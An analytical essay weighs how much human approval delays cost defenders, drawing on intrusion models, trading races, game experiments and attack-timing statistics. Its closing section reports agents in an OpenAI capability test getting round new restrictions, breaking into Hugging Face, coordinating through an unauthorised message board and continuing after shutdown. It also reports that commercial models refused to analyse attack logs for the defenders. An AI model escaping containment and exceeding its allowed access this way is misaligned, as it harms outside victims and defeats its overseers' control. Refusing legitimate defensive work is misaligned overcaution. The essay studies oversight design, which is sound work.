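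Defenders can deliberately slow an intruder by throttling large transfers, locking accounts after failed logins or, as Lohn notes, requiring human approval before risky actions. If an intruder must wait ten minutes for someone to approve a new administrator account, a one-minute attack takes 11 minutes. A defender whose own response is delayed by ten minutes then has one minute to detect the intruder. At a rate of ten detections a minute, the intruder's chance of success is exp(−10), or 0.0045 per cent, the same as if neither side had to wait for a person.

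Requiring human approval helps the defence only if the defending software keeps watching while the request waits, the intruder cannot bypass the approval step, and the approver does not approve every request. It also makes honest employees wait. Still, a human decision can help or harm the defence, depending on whether the intruder or the defender needs it.

Attackers often move slowly because hurrying sets off alarms. In the model, a hurried attack would raise λ and lower τ. A known delay weakens this deterrent, because an intruder who expects the response to take ten minutes has no need to hide if the attack can be finished in nine.

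### Where the layered model is too optimistic

The tiny probabilities come from multiplying ten separate chances, which is valid only if the layers are independent. Suppose that one intruder in 100 has stolen an administrator's password that opens every layer. The overall chance of success is then at least 1 per cent, however many layers the company builds.

Assuming the same detection rate for every intruder also favours the defender. Suppose half the intruders are noisy, with a detection rate of 0.19 a minute, and half are quiet, with a rate of 0.01. The average is still 0.1, but an intruder chosen at random now succeeds 18 per cent of the time instead of 0.0045 per cent, because 37 per cent of the quiet ones get through. Treating unequal intruders as equal therefore makes the defence look much safer than it is, whereas Lohn shows that treating unequal layers as equal errs on the safe side.

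Evidence from software patching suggests that real delays do vary this much. Yun and colleagues examined more than 4,000 flaws in open-source software and found that very long patching times were much more common than a constant rate would produce. This is a reason not to believe any result as small as 0.0045 per cent, though it gives no figure for λ because patching a flaw isn't the same as noticing an intruder.

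Removal may also fail. If one attempt in 20 fails and the defender can detect the intruder again, the effect is the same as lowering the detection rate by 5 per cent, and the intruder's chance rises only to 0.0075 per cent. If a failed removal leaves him with a hidden way back in and nobody looks for him any more, his chance is about 5 per cent. A hasty automatic removal could well miss that hidden way in, in which case the benefit of human review would make up for some of the time it takes.

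An intruder who finishes before anyone can act wins whether or not the layers are independent, and the other assumptions do not change this either. In a longer attack, the assumptions do affect how much the defender loses by waiting. Whether the intruder is hard to detect or has a stolen password then matters more than a ten-minute delay.

Researchers have seldom tested models of this kind on anything like a working network. Hammar's doctoral thesis, *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2024), reports that earlier response systems with mathematical guarantees had been validated only analytically or in simulation. Hammar built his models from measurements of an emulated copy of a network, then tested the resulting strategies on that copy. This is a better test than simulation alone, but it still falls short of testing the strategies in a company under attack.

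### FlipIt: a contest with no finish

In Lohn's model the intruder either reaches the last layer or doesn't, but in many real contests control passes back and forth, and each side wants to hold it for as much of the time as possible. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models such a contest. Two players compete for one resource, such as a server or a password. Either can seize it at any moment for a fixed cost, but neither can see who holds it until moving. Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues (2012) applied the game to practical questions such as how often to reset passwords and replace encryption keys.

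In the simplest version, both players move at regular intervals from a random starting time. If the defender resets the server every two hours and the attacker retakes it every hour, the attacker's next move after each reset is equally likely to come at any point in the following hour. The defender therefore keeps control for an average of half an hour out of every two hours, or a quarter of the time. In general, a player who moves at a fraction *f* of their rival's rate holds the resource for *f*/2 of the time.

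As the defender becomes slower relative to the attacker, his share of control falls in proportion, with no sudden collapse. If both players move 100 times as often, the defender still holds the server for a quarter of the time. If people still reset it every two hours while the attacker's machine moves 100 times as often, the defender holds it for 18 seconds after each reset, or 0.25 per cent of the time. Neither player reacts to anything in this version of the model, so this loss comes from moving less often than the attacker, not from reacting late.

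Each reset gives the defender control of the server for, on average, half the time between the attacker's moves. If a reset takes the server offline for a minute and gives him 18 seconds of control, he does better never to reset it. A fast enough player can therefore drive a slower one out of the game.

If a defender resets the server at regular intervals, an attacker who discovers the timetable can strike just after every reset and hold the server almost permanently while moving no more often than the defender. Unpredictability can therefore be worth more than speed. The theory on this is limited. According to *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015), the original analysis finds a full equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy, only for regular players with random starting times. *QFlip* (2019), which trains a player to adapt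 to its opponent, notes that the original analysis left open how to design adaptive strategies in general.

### Finding the flaw first, or repairing it sooner

A newer model separates speed before a break-in from speed after it. In the game that Majumdar and Chavan (2026) set out in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, the defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws and how much on repairing the damage. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. Both then race to find the same flaw. If the attacker finds flaws at rate *A* and the defender at rate *m*, the attacker gets there first with probability

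*A*/(*A* + *m*).

The speed of repair doesn't appear in that formula. An attacker who wins the race can use the flaw until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/μ on average, where μ is the repair rate. If the attacker searches equally hard whatever happens, faster repair shortens each compromise but doesn't prevent any.

Most attackers search less when repair is faster, because a flaw that will soon be fixed is worth less to them. Majumdar and Chavan show that an attacker stops searching once *m* × μ reaches a threshold, which is higher when the flaw is worth more to him and lower when searching costs more. In their baseline case, half of all flaws lead to a compromise. A defender who spends only on repair lowers that to 36 per cent and cuts the expected compromise time per flaw from 0.50 to 0.22 in the model's units.

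The result is different when the defender pays for both discovery and repair. Majumdar and Chavan compare a defender who can buy faster repair with one who can't. The first buys much less discovery, because faster repair provides some of the protection, and both end up with the same 58 per cent chance of compromise. But the expected compromise time is 0.25 with faster repair and 0.58 without it. The chance of compromise is unchanged here only because the defender with faster repair spends less on discovery.

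When Majumdar and Chavan halve the cost of attacking, the best plan puts all the additional money into repair. If AI mostly makes attacks cheaper, this supports the case for faster responses. They describe their parameters as illustrative, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

Human approval would be part of the repair time, and in this model it does limited harm. The defender loses a fixed amount for every minute the compromise lasts, so a ten-minute wait adds ten minutes' worth of damage, plus the effect of any extra effort it encourages from the attacker. There is no threshold at which the delay suddenly causes a total loss.

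Whether a real delay behaves like this or like the one in the table depends on what the intruder wants. An intruder who hijacks a company's servers to run his own programs gains a little more with each minute, while one who wants an encryption key only needs to get it once, and repairing the server afterwards doesn't undo the theft. Measured attack times are useful for judging approval delays mainly in the second case, because the effect of the delay there depends on how long it is compared with the attack.

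### When responding costs more than it saves

So far every response has been correct. Suppose instead that the manager's review prevents 20 wrongful disconnections for each real intrusion, that each disconnection would have cost the company $500, and that a breach costs $10 million. All these figures are invented. The review then saves $10,000 per intrusion. At the original speed in the table, the ten-minute delay raises the chance of a breach by 0.0078 percentage points, an expected cost of $780 per intrusion. If both machines are about three times faster, the expected cost of the delay equals the saving. If they are ten times faster, it is nearly $10 million, even though the manager makes no more mistakes than before.

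Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, models a defender who always knows whether his system is normal, under attack or compromised. At each step he can wait, defend or reset the system. Kreidl proves that, even with perfect detection, defending during an attack is sometimes the policy with the higher long-run cost.

Defending against attacks can cost more than letting them succeed, as a hypothetical example shows. At each step, a normal system has a 10 per cent chance of coming under attack, and an attack left alone has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. An attack does no damage until it succeeds, and a reset costs 100 and always restores the system. A defender who waits for each attack to succeed and then resets pays 100 every 21 steps on average, or about 4.8 a step. If he instead defends during attacks, with a 50 per cent chance per step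 of ending them, he stops ten out of 11. But if each step of defending costs 30, he pays about 5.3 a step overall, more than if he had only reset the system after each successful attack. Defending is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 26 a step.

Part of the reason is that an attacker soon returns after the defender drives it off, while one left alone spends ten steps on each attack. A real attacker might behave differently. A journal rejected Kreidl's manuscript in 2010 because the reviewers thought the model too simple to be of practical use, and he posted it 15 years later, describing it as "essentially unreviewed". The arithmetic is easy to check, and the reviewers' complaint is about how far it applies.

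It applies best to damage that a reset can undo, such as a defaced website or a hijacked server that the company can rebuild from a clean copy. In such cases, a person who is slow to authorise an expensive defence may save the company money. In Kreidl's model, it is best to reset at the first sign of attack if a breach is catastrophic and resets don't always work, and resetting early is also better when attacks are rare or fast. With real detectors, that means resetting for false alarms too.

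## Trading and games: what happens when one machine is slower

The models of intrusion estimate the effect of a delay from assumed rates, whereas stock exchanges and computer games provide measurements. On an exchange, rival programs often receive the same news at the same moment and respond in much the same way, so they differ mainly in speed. In a game, an experimenter can slow one player down without changing anything else.

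### The race for an outdated price

A trading firm can earn money by offering to buy a share for slightly less than it is worth and to sell it for slightly more. The danger is that the share's value changes and somebody accepts the old offer before the firm can withdraw it. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that this danger comes from the way exchanges process orders. With invented prices and ten firms, it works like this:

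1. A share is worth $100.00. Firm A offers to buy it at $99.99 or sell it at $100.01.
2. The price of a related contract jumps in Chicago, and every firm's computer works out that the share is now worth $100.10.
3. Firm A sends a message withdrawing its offer to sell at $100.01.
4. At the same moment, the other nine firms send orders to buy at $100.01.
5. The exchange processes the ten messages one at a time. If A's message comes first, A loses nothing. If another firm's order comes first, that firm makes nine cents and the other eight get nothing.

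Economists call this sniping. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, calculates that when *N* firms have identical machines, the firm with the outdated offer loses the race with probability (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 90 per cent here. A usually loses even though every firm saw the news at the same time, because any one of its nine rivals can beat it. A firm that was always ahead of the rest would win every race, whether its lead was a millisecond or a microsecond, because only the order of arrival at the exchange counts.

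### Why faster machines don't end the race

In 2010, a company called Spread Networks invested $300 million in a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. According to Budish, the cable was quickly obsolete. The prize for being first doesn't depend on how fast traders are, so they have a reason to keep spending on speed even when everyone is already fast.

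Suppose that for each ten-cent jump in the share's value, nine ordinary investors trade with firm A and each pays it a margin of one cent. A collects nine cents from them. It also loses nine cents in 90 per cent of the jumps, or 8.1 cents on average, which leaves it 0.9 cents. Each of the other firms wins nine cents a tenth of the time, so it also makes 0.9 cents. No firm would do better by changing roles, and the margin stays at one cent. More generally, if *v* investors trade for each jump of size *J*, the margin *m* settles where

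*vm* = *J* − *m*.

This equation does not include the speed of the machines or the number of firms, so making every machine ten times faster would leave the margin and the prize unchanged. The equation is a simplified version of the published model, in which jumps vary in size.

The number of firms depends on what fast machines cost. New firms join until each one's earnings only just cover its spending on speed, which in this case happens when ten firms earn 0.9 cents each. Together they spend the whole nine cents that investors paid, so investors fund the entire race. No firm could drop out without losing its share of that money. Budish found the same pattern in market data from 2005 to 2011, when the arms race had not eliminated the opportunities for profit.

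### Auctions at short intervals

Budish and his co-authors propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, instead of processing them one by one. The exchange would then hold an auction in which everyone trades at the same price. An order that arrived early in the interval would have no advantage over one that arrived late.

Suppose a rival is 100 microseconds faster than firm A. Its lead matters only if news breaks so late in an interval that the rival's order reaches the auction in time and A's withdrawal doesn't. With intervals of a tenth of a second, that happens for about one piece of news in 1,000. Even then, if several fast firms get their orders in, they have to outbid each other. Each would rather pay $100.09 than miss a share worth $100.10, so A sells at close to the new value and loses little.

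The auctions would also reduce the disadvantage of being careful. Budish, Cramton and Shim told the US futures regulator in a letter that firms would no longer have a reason to sacrifice the reliability of their code for speed. They also expected fewer small versions of the 2010 flash crash. When an exchange processes orders continuously, a firm that spends a millisecond on a safety check can lose nearly every race. With an auction every tenth of a second, the same check makes the firm late for about one auction in 100.

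This is the clearest example of a rule that lets safety constraints be adopted with little sacrifice and without putting anyone at a disadvantage. But it works only because every order has to pass through the exchange, and, as with trading halts, armies have no equivalent.

### How long the races last and what they cost

Ordinary market records leave out the losers of these races, because a failed order never changes the list of offers. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, obtained the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange. Their data contain about 2.2 billion messages, covering shares in 350 of the largest UK companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same offer, some succeeded and some failed, and the messages came too close together for the second participant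 to be reacting to the first.

Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The median gap between the first success and the first failure was 46 microseconds, and the most common gap was between 5 and 10 microseconds. A person's reaction time of a quarter of a second is more than 5,000 times the median gap. For an average share, the races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22 per cent of its trading.

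The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races were unprofitable when measured one second later. Over a year, the stakes came to about £60 million in the UK. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate this to about $5 billion a year for share trading worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how they define a race. They estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17 per cent. The global figure is based on nine weeks of data from one exchange more than a decade ago, so it is only a rough guide to the cost today.

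The figures also describe races between firms of nearly equal speed. The main method leaves out anyone who arrived more than half a millisecond after the leader, so it can't show how often a much slower firm came too late. Six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and of the losses, and they mostly lost to each other.

Slower firms stayed in business, though. Firms outside the top six had made 58 per cent of the offers that other traders took in races. Aquilina and colleagues show that a slow firm can lose every race and still break even. In the example, it would collect nine cents from investors for each jump, lose nine cents to snipers, and spend nothing on speed. A defender can likewise survive being slower if each loss is small and gains elsewhere offset it. But a company that loses its customers' medical records can't make up for that by raising its prices slightly.

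As a safety constraint, the exchange sends every order through a gateway that checks it for errors and risk before processing. The median message took about 150 microseconds to go through the exchange's systems, more than three times the median gap between winner and loser. A firm that faced this delay alone would lose most of its races, but every firm faces it, so the checks hardly affect who wins. Gateways vary slightly in speed, however, and in about 4 per cent of races a message that arrived slightly later was processed first.

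### Games with added reaction time

In early experiments, researchers slowed game-playing AI to make matches against people fairer. The agents in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reacted in 33 milliseconds, compared with more than 200 for people. They learned to play the fast fighting game fairly well with an extra delay of two or four video frames, about 33 or 67 milliseconds, but their performance dropped sharply at around six to ten frames. In 2018, OpenAI raised the reaction time of OpenAI Five, its agents for the team game Dota 2, from 80 to 200 milliseconds. However, a change like that shows how much the delay weakens play only if the old and new versions play each other.

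In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum (2018) tested delay more systematically. They trained agents on six Atari games with delays of up to a third of a second. Longer delays clearly lowered scores on five of the games, with mixed results on the sixth. They also trained agents against the built-in opponent in Super Smash Bros. Melee, with delays from zero to a quarter of a second. Agents with longer delays learned more slowly and did worse.

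An agent with a delay has to choose an action without knowing what the game will look like when the action takes effect. It also has to account for the actions it has chosen but not yet carried out. With *A* possible actions and a delay of *d* steps, there are *A*ᵈ possible queues of waiting actions, so ten actions and a delay of six steps give a million possible queues.

Firoiu and colleagues gave some agents a model that predicted the game's state when their next action would take effect. Against the built-in opponent, these agents did slightly worse, partly because the extra computing slowed their training. But when agents played each other, those that predicted across the whole delay clearly beat those that predicted across half of it or none.

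In the final test, agents with a delay of about 200 milliseconds or slightly more played a professional ranked 41st in the world. The agent without prediction lost all six of its games. The predicting agents won five and lost ten. This is weak evidence that prediction helps, because if the two kinds of agent were equally good, all five wins would still go to the predicting agents by chance about 15 per cent of the time. The two kinds of agent had also trained for different lengths of time.

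A defender that knows approval takes four minutes could use the same method and request the action it expects to be right when approval arrives. But it would have to predict its opponent, and Firoiu and colleagues' model treated the opponent as just another part of the game. An attacker who knew about the delay could change course during it. Prediction also takes time, and at a delay of 300 milliseconds the predicting agent could no longer keep up with the game.

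### Faster models against better ones

Delay brought no benefit in those games. People accept the delay of oversight or longer reasoning because they expect better decisions, so a fair test has to let the slower side decide better.

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, ran such tests with language models from one family, Qwen2.5. A larger model is usually more capable but takes longer to answer. Storing a model's numbers with fewer bits makes it faster and less accurate. Kang and colleagues had the models trade shares in a simulation and play the fighting game Street Fighter. Some of their results were:

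| Contest | Model size (billions of parameters) | Bits per number | Reply time (milliseconds) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | 14 | 7.2 | 713 | 26.5% gain |
| Trading | 14 | 16 | 1,302 | 17.2% gain |
| Trading | 7 | 16 | 619 | 3.3% loss |
| Trading | 7 | 8 | 394 | 12.9% loss |
| Street Fighter | 3 | 6.8 | 195 | Rating 5.99 |
| Street Fighter | 3 | 8 | 222 | Rating 2.19 |
| Street Fighter | 7 | 8 | 394 | Rating −0.44 |
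| Street Fighter | 1.5 | 8 | 142 | Rating −1.25 |

In trading, the biggest model made money even when it was the slowest, while the faster, smaller model lost money. Speed still helped the 14-billion-parameter model, but only while its decisions stayed good. When Kang and colleagues compressed it further so that it replied in 623 milliseconds, its gain fell to 12.9 per cent, and at 558 milliseconds it no longer worked as a trader.

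Street Fighter is the only one of the two contests in which a smaller, faster model beat a larger one, and even there the fastest model did badly. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so replying in less than 200 milliseconds brings no further benefit. In a separate comparison, a compressed 3-billion-parameter model that replied in 200 milliseconds won 80 per cent of its matches against the full-precision version. It won only 12.5 per cent when it was compressed further to reply in 178 milliseconds.

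The trading result is the less reliable of the two. It comes from two shares, Nvidia and Amazon, on a single day, and the 26 per cent gain is far beyond what real traders sustain daily. The simulation reduced each trader's profit steadily as its reply time increased, on the assumption that slow traders would lose some of their profit but not all of it. On a real exchange, 713 milliseconds would be about 15,000 times the median winning gap. Chance also seems to have affected the results. One version of the 7-billion model was only eight milliseconds faster than another and stored at slightly lower precision, yet it lost 7.3 per cent instead of 12.9. The Street Fighter results rest on 40 matches for each pair of models, so the difference between winning 80 per cent and 72.5 per cent is three matches.

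### Slowing a model in StarCraft

TextStarCraft II lets a language model play StarCraft II, a war game about building an economy and an army, by reading and writing text. In a small experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, played against the game's easiest built-in opponent while the experimenter delayed its replies by increasing amounts and changed nothing else. The model played ten games at each setting.

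| Average reply time | 6 s | 12 s | 18 s | 25 s | 31 s | 37 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won out of ten | 10 | 10 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Doubling the reply time made no visible difference, but at six times the original reply time the model lost every game. Its instructions still looked sensible to the experimenter, but they came too late to replace the buildings and troops it was losing. The game carries out queued instructions while the model prepares its next reply, which probably helped the model at the shorter delays.

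With ten games per setting, the exact shape of the decline is uncertain. A player who wins three-quarters of its games on average would still win ten in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The model could be slow and still win only because its opponent was so weak. In earlier tests by other researchers, in which the game paused until each reply arrived, the model had won 11 of 20 games against a much harder opponent. In real time it won none against that opponent, even without added delay.

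### How long a decision stays right

The most recent evidence comes from *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026), which tested current models on eight invented scenarios in which the right decision keeps changing. In one, the model must decide when to stop recording a phone call because a customer is reading out card details. Each decision stays in force until the next one arrives. Lin and Wang measured the share of time that the decision in force was correct, then recalculated it for update intervals from half a second to eight seconds.

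GPT-6 Astra, set to its lowest level of reasoning, gave the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time when lateness didn't count, and typically took 2.35 seconds. Jev, a commercial model built for quick decisions, took 0.23 seconds and was right 62.4 per cent of the time. With updates every eight seconds, Astra's decision was correct 87.5 per cent of the time and Jev's 61.6 per cent. Averaged across all speeds, with fast and slow conditions weighted equally, Jev did better, at 58.5 per cent against Astra's 49.5 per cent.

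A simple formula explains the reversal. If a model is always right but answers *L* seconds late, and the right decision changes every *T* seconds on average, the decision in force is correct for a fraction

1 − *L*/*T*

of the time, provided that *L* is shorter than the time each decision stays right. By this formula, a perfect model that takes 2.35 seconds beats an instant one that is right 62 per cent of the time if decisions stay right for more than about six seconds. The same calculation applies to people. A manager who takes four minutes and never makes a mistake does better than instant software that is right 90 per cent of the time only if the situation stays the same for more than 40 minutes. This counts every minute of error equally, so it understates the value of the manager when a wrong action can't be undone.

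Lin and Wang also measured how turning off reasoning affects a model's speed and score. Without reasoning, Terra, one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, was 0.77 seconds faster, and its average score rose from 52.1 to 55.5 per cent even though it made more mistakes. Luna, another GPT-5.6 model, was 1.13 seconds faster, but its accuracy fell sharply and its score dropped from 45.5 to 30.9 per cent. So reasoning took about a second, and whether it was worth the delay depended on how well the model could decide without it.

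The best result, 69.5 per cent, came from combining a fast model from Perplexity, which decided immediately, with Astra, which corrected it afterwards. The fast model alone scored 63.4 per cent. This arrangement resembles human-on-the-loop oversight, in which the slower but better judge intervenes after the system has acted.

Corrections can also do harm if they arrive after the situation has changed. Lin and Wang paired Jev with Terra and sent updates every second. Jev alone was right 56.7 per cent of the time, but this fell to 49.4 per cent when Terra's late corrections replaced Jev's newer decisions. Ignoring any correction based on older information than the current decision brought the score back to 56.7 per cent, no better than Jev alone. A person who overrides a fast system could make the same mistake by correcting a decision that the system has already replaced.

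These scenarios had no opponent trying to exploit the delay, and Lin and Wang calculated the combined scores from separate recordings instead of running the models together. An opponent would probably make the slow model's position worse by deliberately changing the situation just after the model had started thinking.

### Which conflicts are races

A small speed advantage decides the outcome when both sides want the same thing, they learn of the opportunity at about the same time, and whoever gets it first keeps it. Sniping meets all these conditions. In StarCraft, a player makes hundreds of decisions, few of which settle the game alone, and can prepare for attacks. Good planning can therefore make up for slow reactions, unless the delay is so long that the plan no longer fits the situation.

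Two drone swarms within range of each other are in something close to a pure race if whichever fires first destroys the other. The same is true of an intruder copying an encryption key and a defender cutting the connection, once both know what the other is doing. The publication of a software flaw also starts something like the sniping race, because attackers and defenders get the same news and an unrepaired server is like an outdated offer. But building an attack takes much longer than sending an order to an exchange, and a defender who is an hour slow may still be in time to protect servers that nobody has attacked yet.

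A missile defence system has to act before the engagement window closes. Acting ten seconds before the deadline is no better than acting one second before it, unless the extra time allows a second shot. Similarly, replying faster than the game can carry out moves brings no benefit in Street Fighter.

Most of a long intrusion is more like StarCraft. An intruder may spend weeks exploring a network, and a defender who understands what the intruder wants can do more than one who only reacts quickly. The same is true of a military campaign or a competition to develop better weapons. In these contests, a better decision is usually worth an hour's delay to consult someone.

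Even a long contest can include short periods when speed matters. A defender who has watched an intruder for a week can take a day to decide when to remove him. But once the first of his stolen accounts stops working, the intruder knows that someone has found him and may start deleting files. The defender is better off getting approval for the whole removal before starting, because waiting for approval between accounts would give the intruder time to act.

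## Cyber defence: measured attack and response times

Security companies publish many figures on how fast attackers work, and people who want to automate defence often quote them. Most of these figures time a single stage of an intrusion, and few measure response latency. A short stage is a problem for defenders only if they have to act before it ends.

### From a software flaw to an attack

The Zero Day Clock put the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack at less than a day in 2026. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates intrusions, found that attackers in 2025 used flaws an average of seven days before a fix or public warning existed. This figure comes from *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), a summary of Mandiant's annual report by its rival PT Security.

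A negative average can include attacks that came after the repair. If attackers first use one flaw 30 days before its repair comes out, another on the day of its repair and a third nine days after, the average is minus seven days. Faster approval couldn't have prevented the first attack, because there was no repair to approve. The repair could have stopped the third even if a manager took a week to approve it. A company therefore can't tell from the average how much it would gain by letting software install repairs without review. The more attacks come before the repair, the more the defence depends on detecting and removing intruders.

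### From first entry to spread

CrowdStrike, which sells intrusion-detection software, measures "breakout time", the time from an intruder's first entry to the first move to another machine. Its *2026 Global Threat Report* put the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes, down from 48 minutes the year before. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. These figures cover only intrusions that CrowdStrike detected and in which the intruder reached another machine.

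Criminals often divide the work of an attack, so that one group breaks in and a second steals the data or demands a ransom. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This is mainly because the first group increasingly installs the second group's software during the break-in, which leaves hardly anything to hand over. Mandiant found hand-offs in only 9 per cent of its investigations in 2025, up from 4 per cent in 2022, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

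The 22-second figure is a good reason to treat a minor-looking infection as urgent. The defender has longer than that to protect the data, because the second group still has to find something worth taking. Some attacks also move only as fast as a phone conversation, because the attacker gets in by calling an employee and persuading them to help. This was the second most common way in, after software flaws.

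### How long defenders take

Detection is usually the defender's longest delay. Mandiant's median "dwell time", the time an intruder spends in a network before being detected, rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, and spies can remain for four months. If a manager took a full day to approve removing an intruder who had been there for 14 days, approval would account for a fifteenth of the total time. Mandiant attributes the rise to spies and disloyal employees who try to stay hidden, so defenders may not have become worse at catching ordinary criminals.

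An analyst has to check whether each alarm is real. If each check took 20 minutes, an analyst who started at once would finish within CrowdStrike's 29 minutes, but the tenth alarm in a queue would wait three hours before the analyst reached it. Even if the company approved responses instantly, an intruder could succeed while the alarm waited to be checked.

CrowdStrike and Mandiant both have a commercial interest in these figures, and Mandiant is part of the business where deSouza runs security products. Their customers are also not a random sample, because companies call Mandiant when they have had a serious security incident. The trends are more reliable than the levels, although a change in the mix of customers could also produce a trend. None of the headline figures separately measures how long a person takes to approve a response, which is the figure most needed to assess the argument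 about human oversight.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Some of the test problems may have been impossible. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers and went looking for them there.

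The detailed times that both companies have published are the best public record of a largely automated attack and the response to it. The table combines OpenAI's August technical report with noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), which summarises the victim's own reconstruction. Times are in UTC.

| Date and time | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June, 20:15 | Agents gain administrator rights over an internal OpenAI service that supplies software packages. |
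| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alarm. Staff investigate and let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After the service fails, OpenAI takes it offline and starts closing the routes the agents used. |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the tests. |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents get round the new restrictions and reach the internet. |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from a Hugging Face server. |
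| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on a Hugging Face server. |
| 11 July, 22:43 | Agents gain administrator rights across several groups of Hugging Face machines. |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Hugging Face records the last action, after its security team has cut network access. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alarm about agents inside OpenAI's own systems. |
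| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | The two companies realise that they are investigating the same attack. |

The agents were active in Hugging Face's systems for about 58 hours. They gained administrator rights six hours and 36 minutes after the first command, and 18 hours after the first theft of secrets. OpenAI gave a figure of under 13 hours in a conference talk summarised in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), presumably because it used a different starting point or a different definition of full control.

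For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent a total of six days in OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research group that tests AI systems. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked for a review of 7 to 13 July only, so the investigation doesn't cover the June alarm or the response on 19 July. The evidence for those is OpenAI's own account.

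### Why nobody stopped the agents sooner

On 11 July the agents performed 7,677 recorded actions, or about one every 11 seconds. No analyst could have judged each of them, but a defender can disconnect a network without doing so. If someone at Hugging Face had received an urgent alarm at the first command and taken an hour to approve the disconnection, the agents would still have been more than five hours away from gaining administrator rights over the machines. An hour would have been too long to prevent all theft, because the agents were sharing the first stolen passwords among themselves 26 minutes after finding a way to get them.

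Nobody received such an alarm in time. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort alarms and connect related ones. Yet according to noze, several of the company's security tools picked up signs of the attack while it was under way, but the alarms did not get the priority they deserved. The agents made their main advance at a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alarm reaches a person within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the alarm about this attack did not reach anyone that quickly.

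OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm in June, and people looked at it the day after the agents had taken over the package service. They correctly traced it to the test but decided that there was no need to stop. Deciding faster would not have helped, because the decision itself was wrong. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's response latency was 22 days, counting from the June alarm. It did interrupt the agents on 5 July, but it restarted the tests two days later without its senior responders understanding that the agents had been talking to each other.

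The delay on 19 July looks more like the one in the argument about human oversight. Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alarm and the first attempt to stop the tests. Two hours and 40 minutes into that period, the agents stole access to OpenAI's store of passwords and keys and read 956 entries. By the time OpenAI acted, the agents also controlled the machines that ran their test environment. A defence that automatically paused the test at 12:03 would have prevented all this, but it would also have interrupted the experiment.

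However, people were investigating what the alarm meant during those five and a half hours, so hardly any of that time can have been spent waiting for approval. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. Had the rule applied on 19 July, it would have stopped the tests by 12:33, more than two hours before the theft. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test if the people on call don't answer.

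The rule keeps a human in charge and limits how long they can take. It suits an AI laboratory well because pausing a test harms nobody outside the company. A hospital that shut down its network whenever staff were unsure for half an hour would put patients at risk.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, in which software reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company improved the monitoring after studying these events, so it is unclear how well it would catch a different kind of attack.

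Even a prompt response would not have ended the incident at once. OpenAI's staff deleted an administrator account eight hours after an agent created it. By 23 July they believed they had shut down all work involving the family of models responsible, but six days later they found another version still running. Hugging Face's defenders could disconnect the agents from the company's network but could not switch them off, and the agents spent the next six days attacking OpenAI instead.

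### Reading 17,000 actions in hours

Cutting the network stopped the agents' access, but Hugging Face still had to find out what they had taken. A stolen password remains useful to an intruder until someone cancels it, so identifying what was stolen is part of removing the intruder. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets because the rest were encoded.

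Hugging Face gave language-model agents a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents reconstructed the order of events, listed the passwords involved, and separated real damage from decoys. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. It did not time people doing the same work, so the comparison is with its staff's experience, but it is easy to believe that the agents were faster. At one minute per event, a person would need about 283 hours to read the log once.

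Hugging Face had to submit real attack commands and code for analysis, and safety filters on the first commercial models it tried blocked the requests. According to noze, these models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, which treated taking an attack program apart like launching one. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on its own computers. This had the unexpected benefit that the stolen passwords in the logs didn't have to leave the company.

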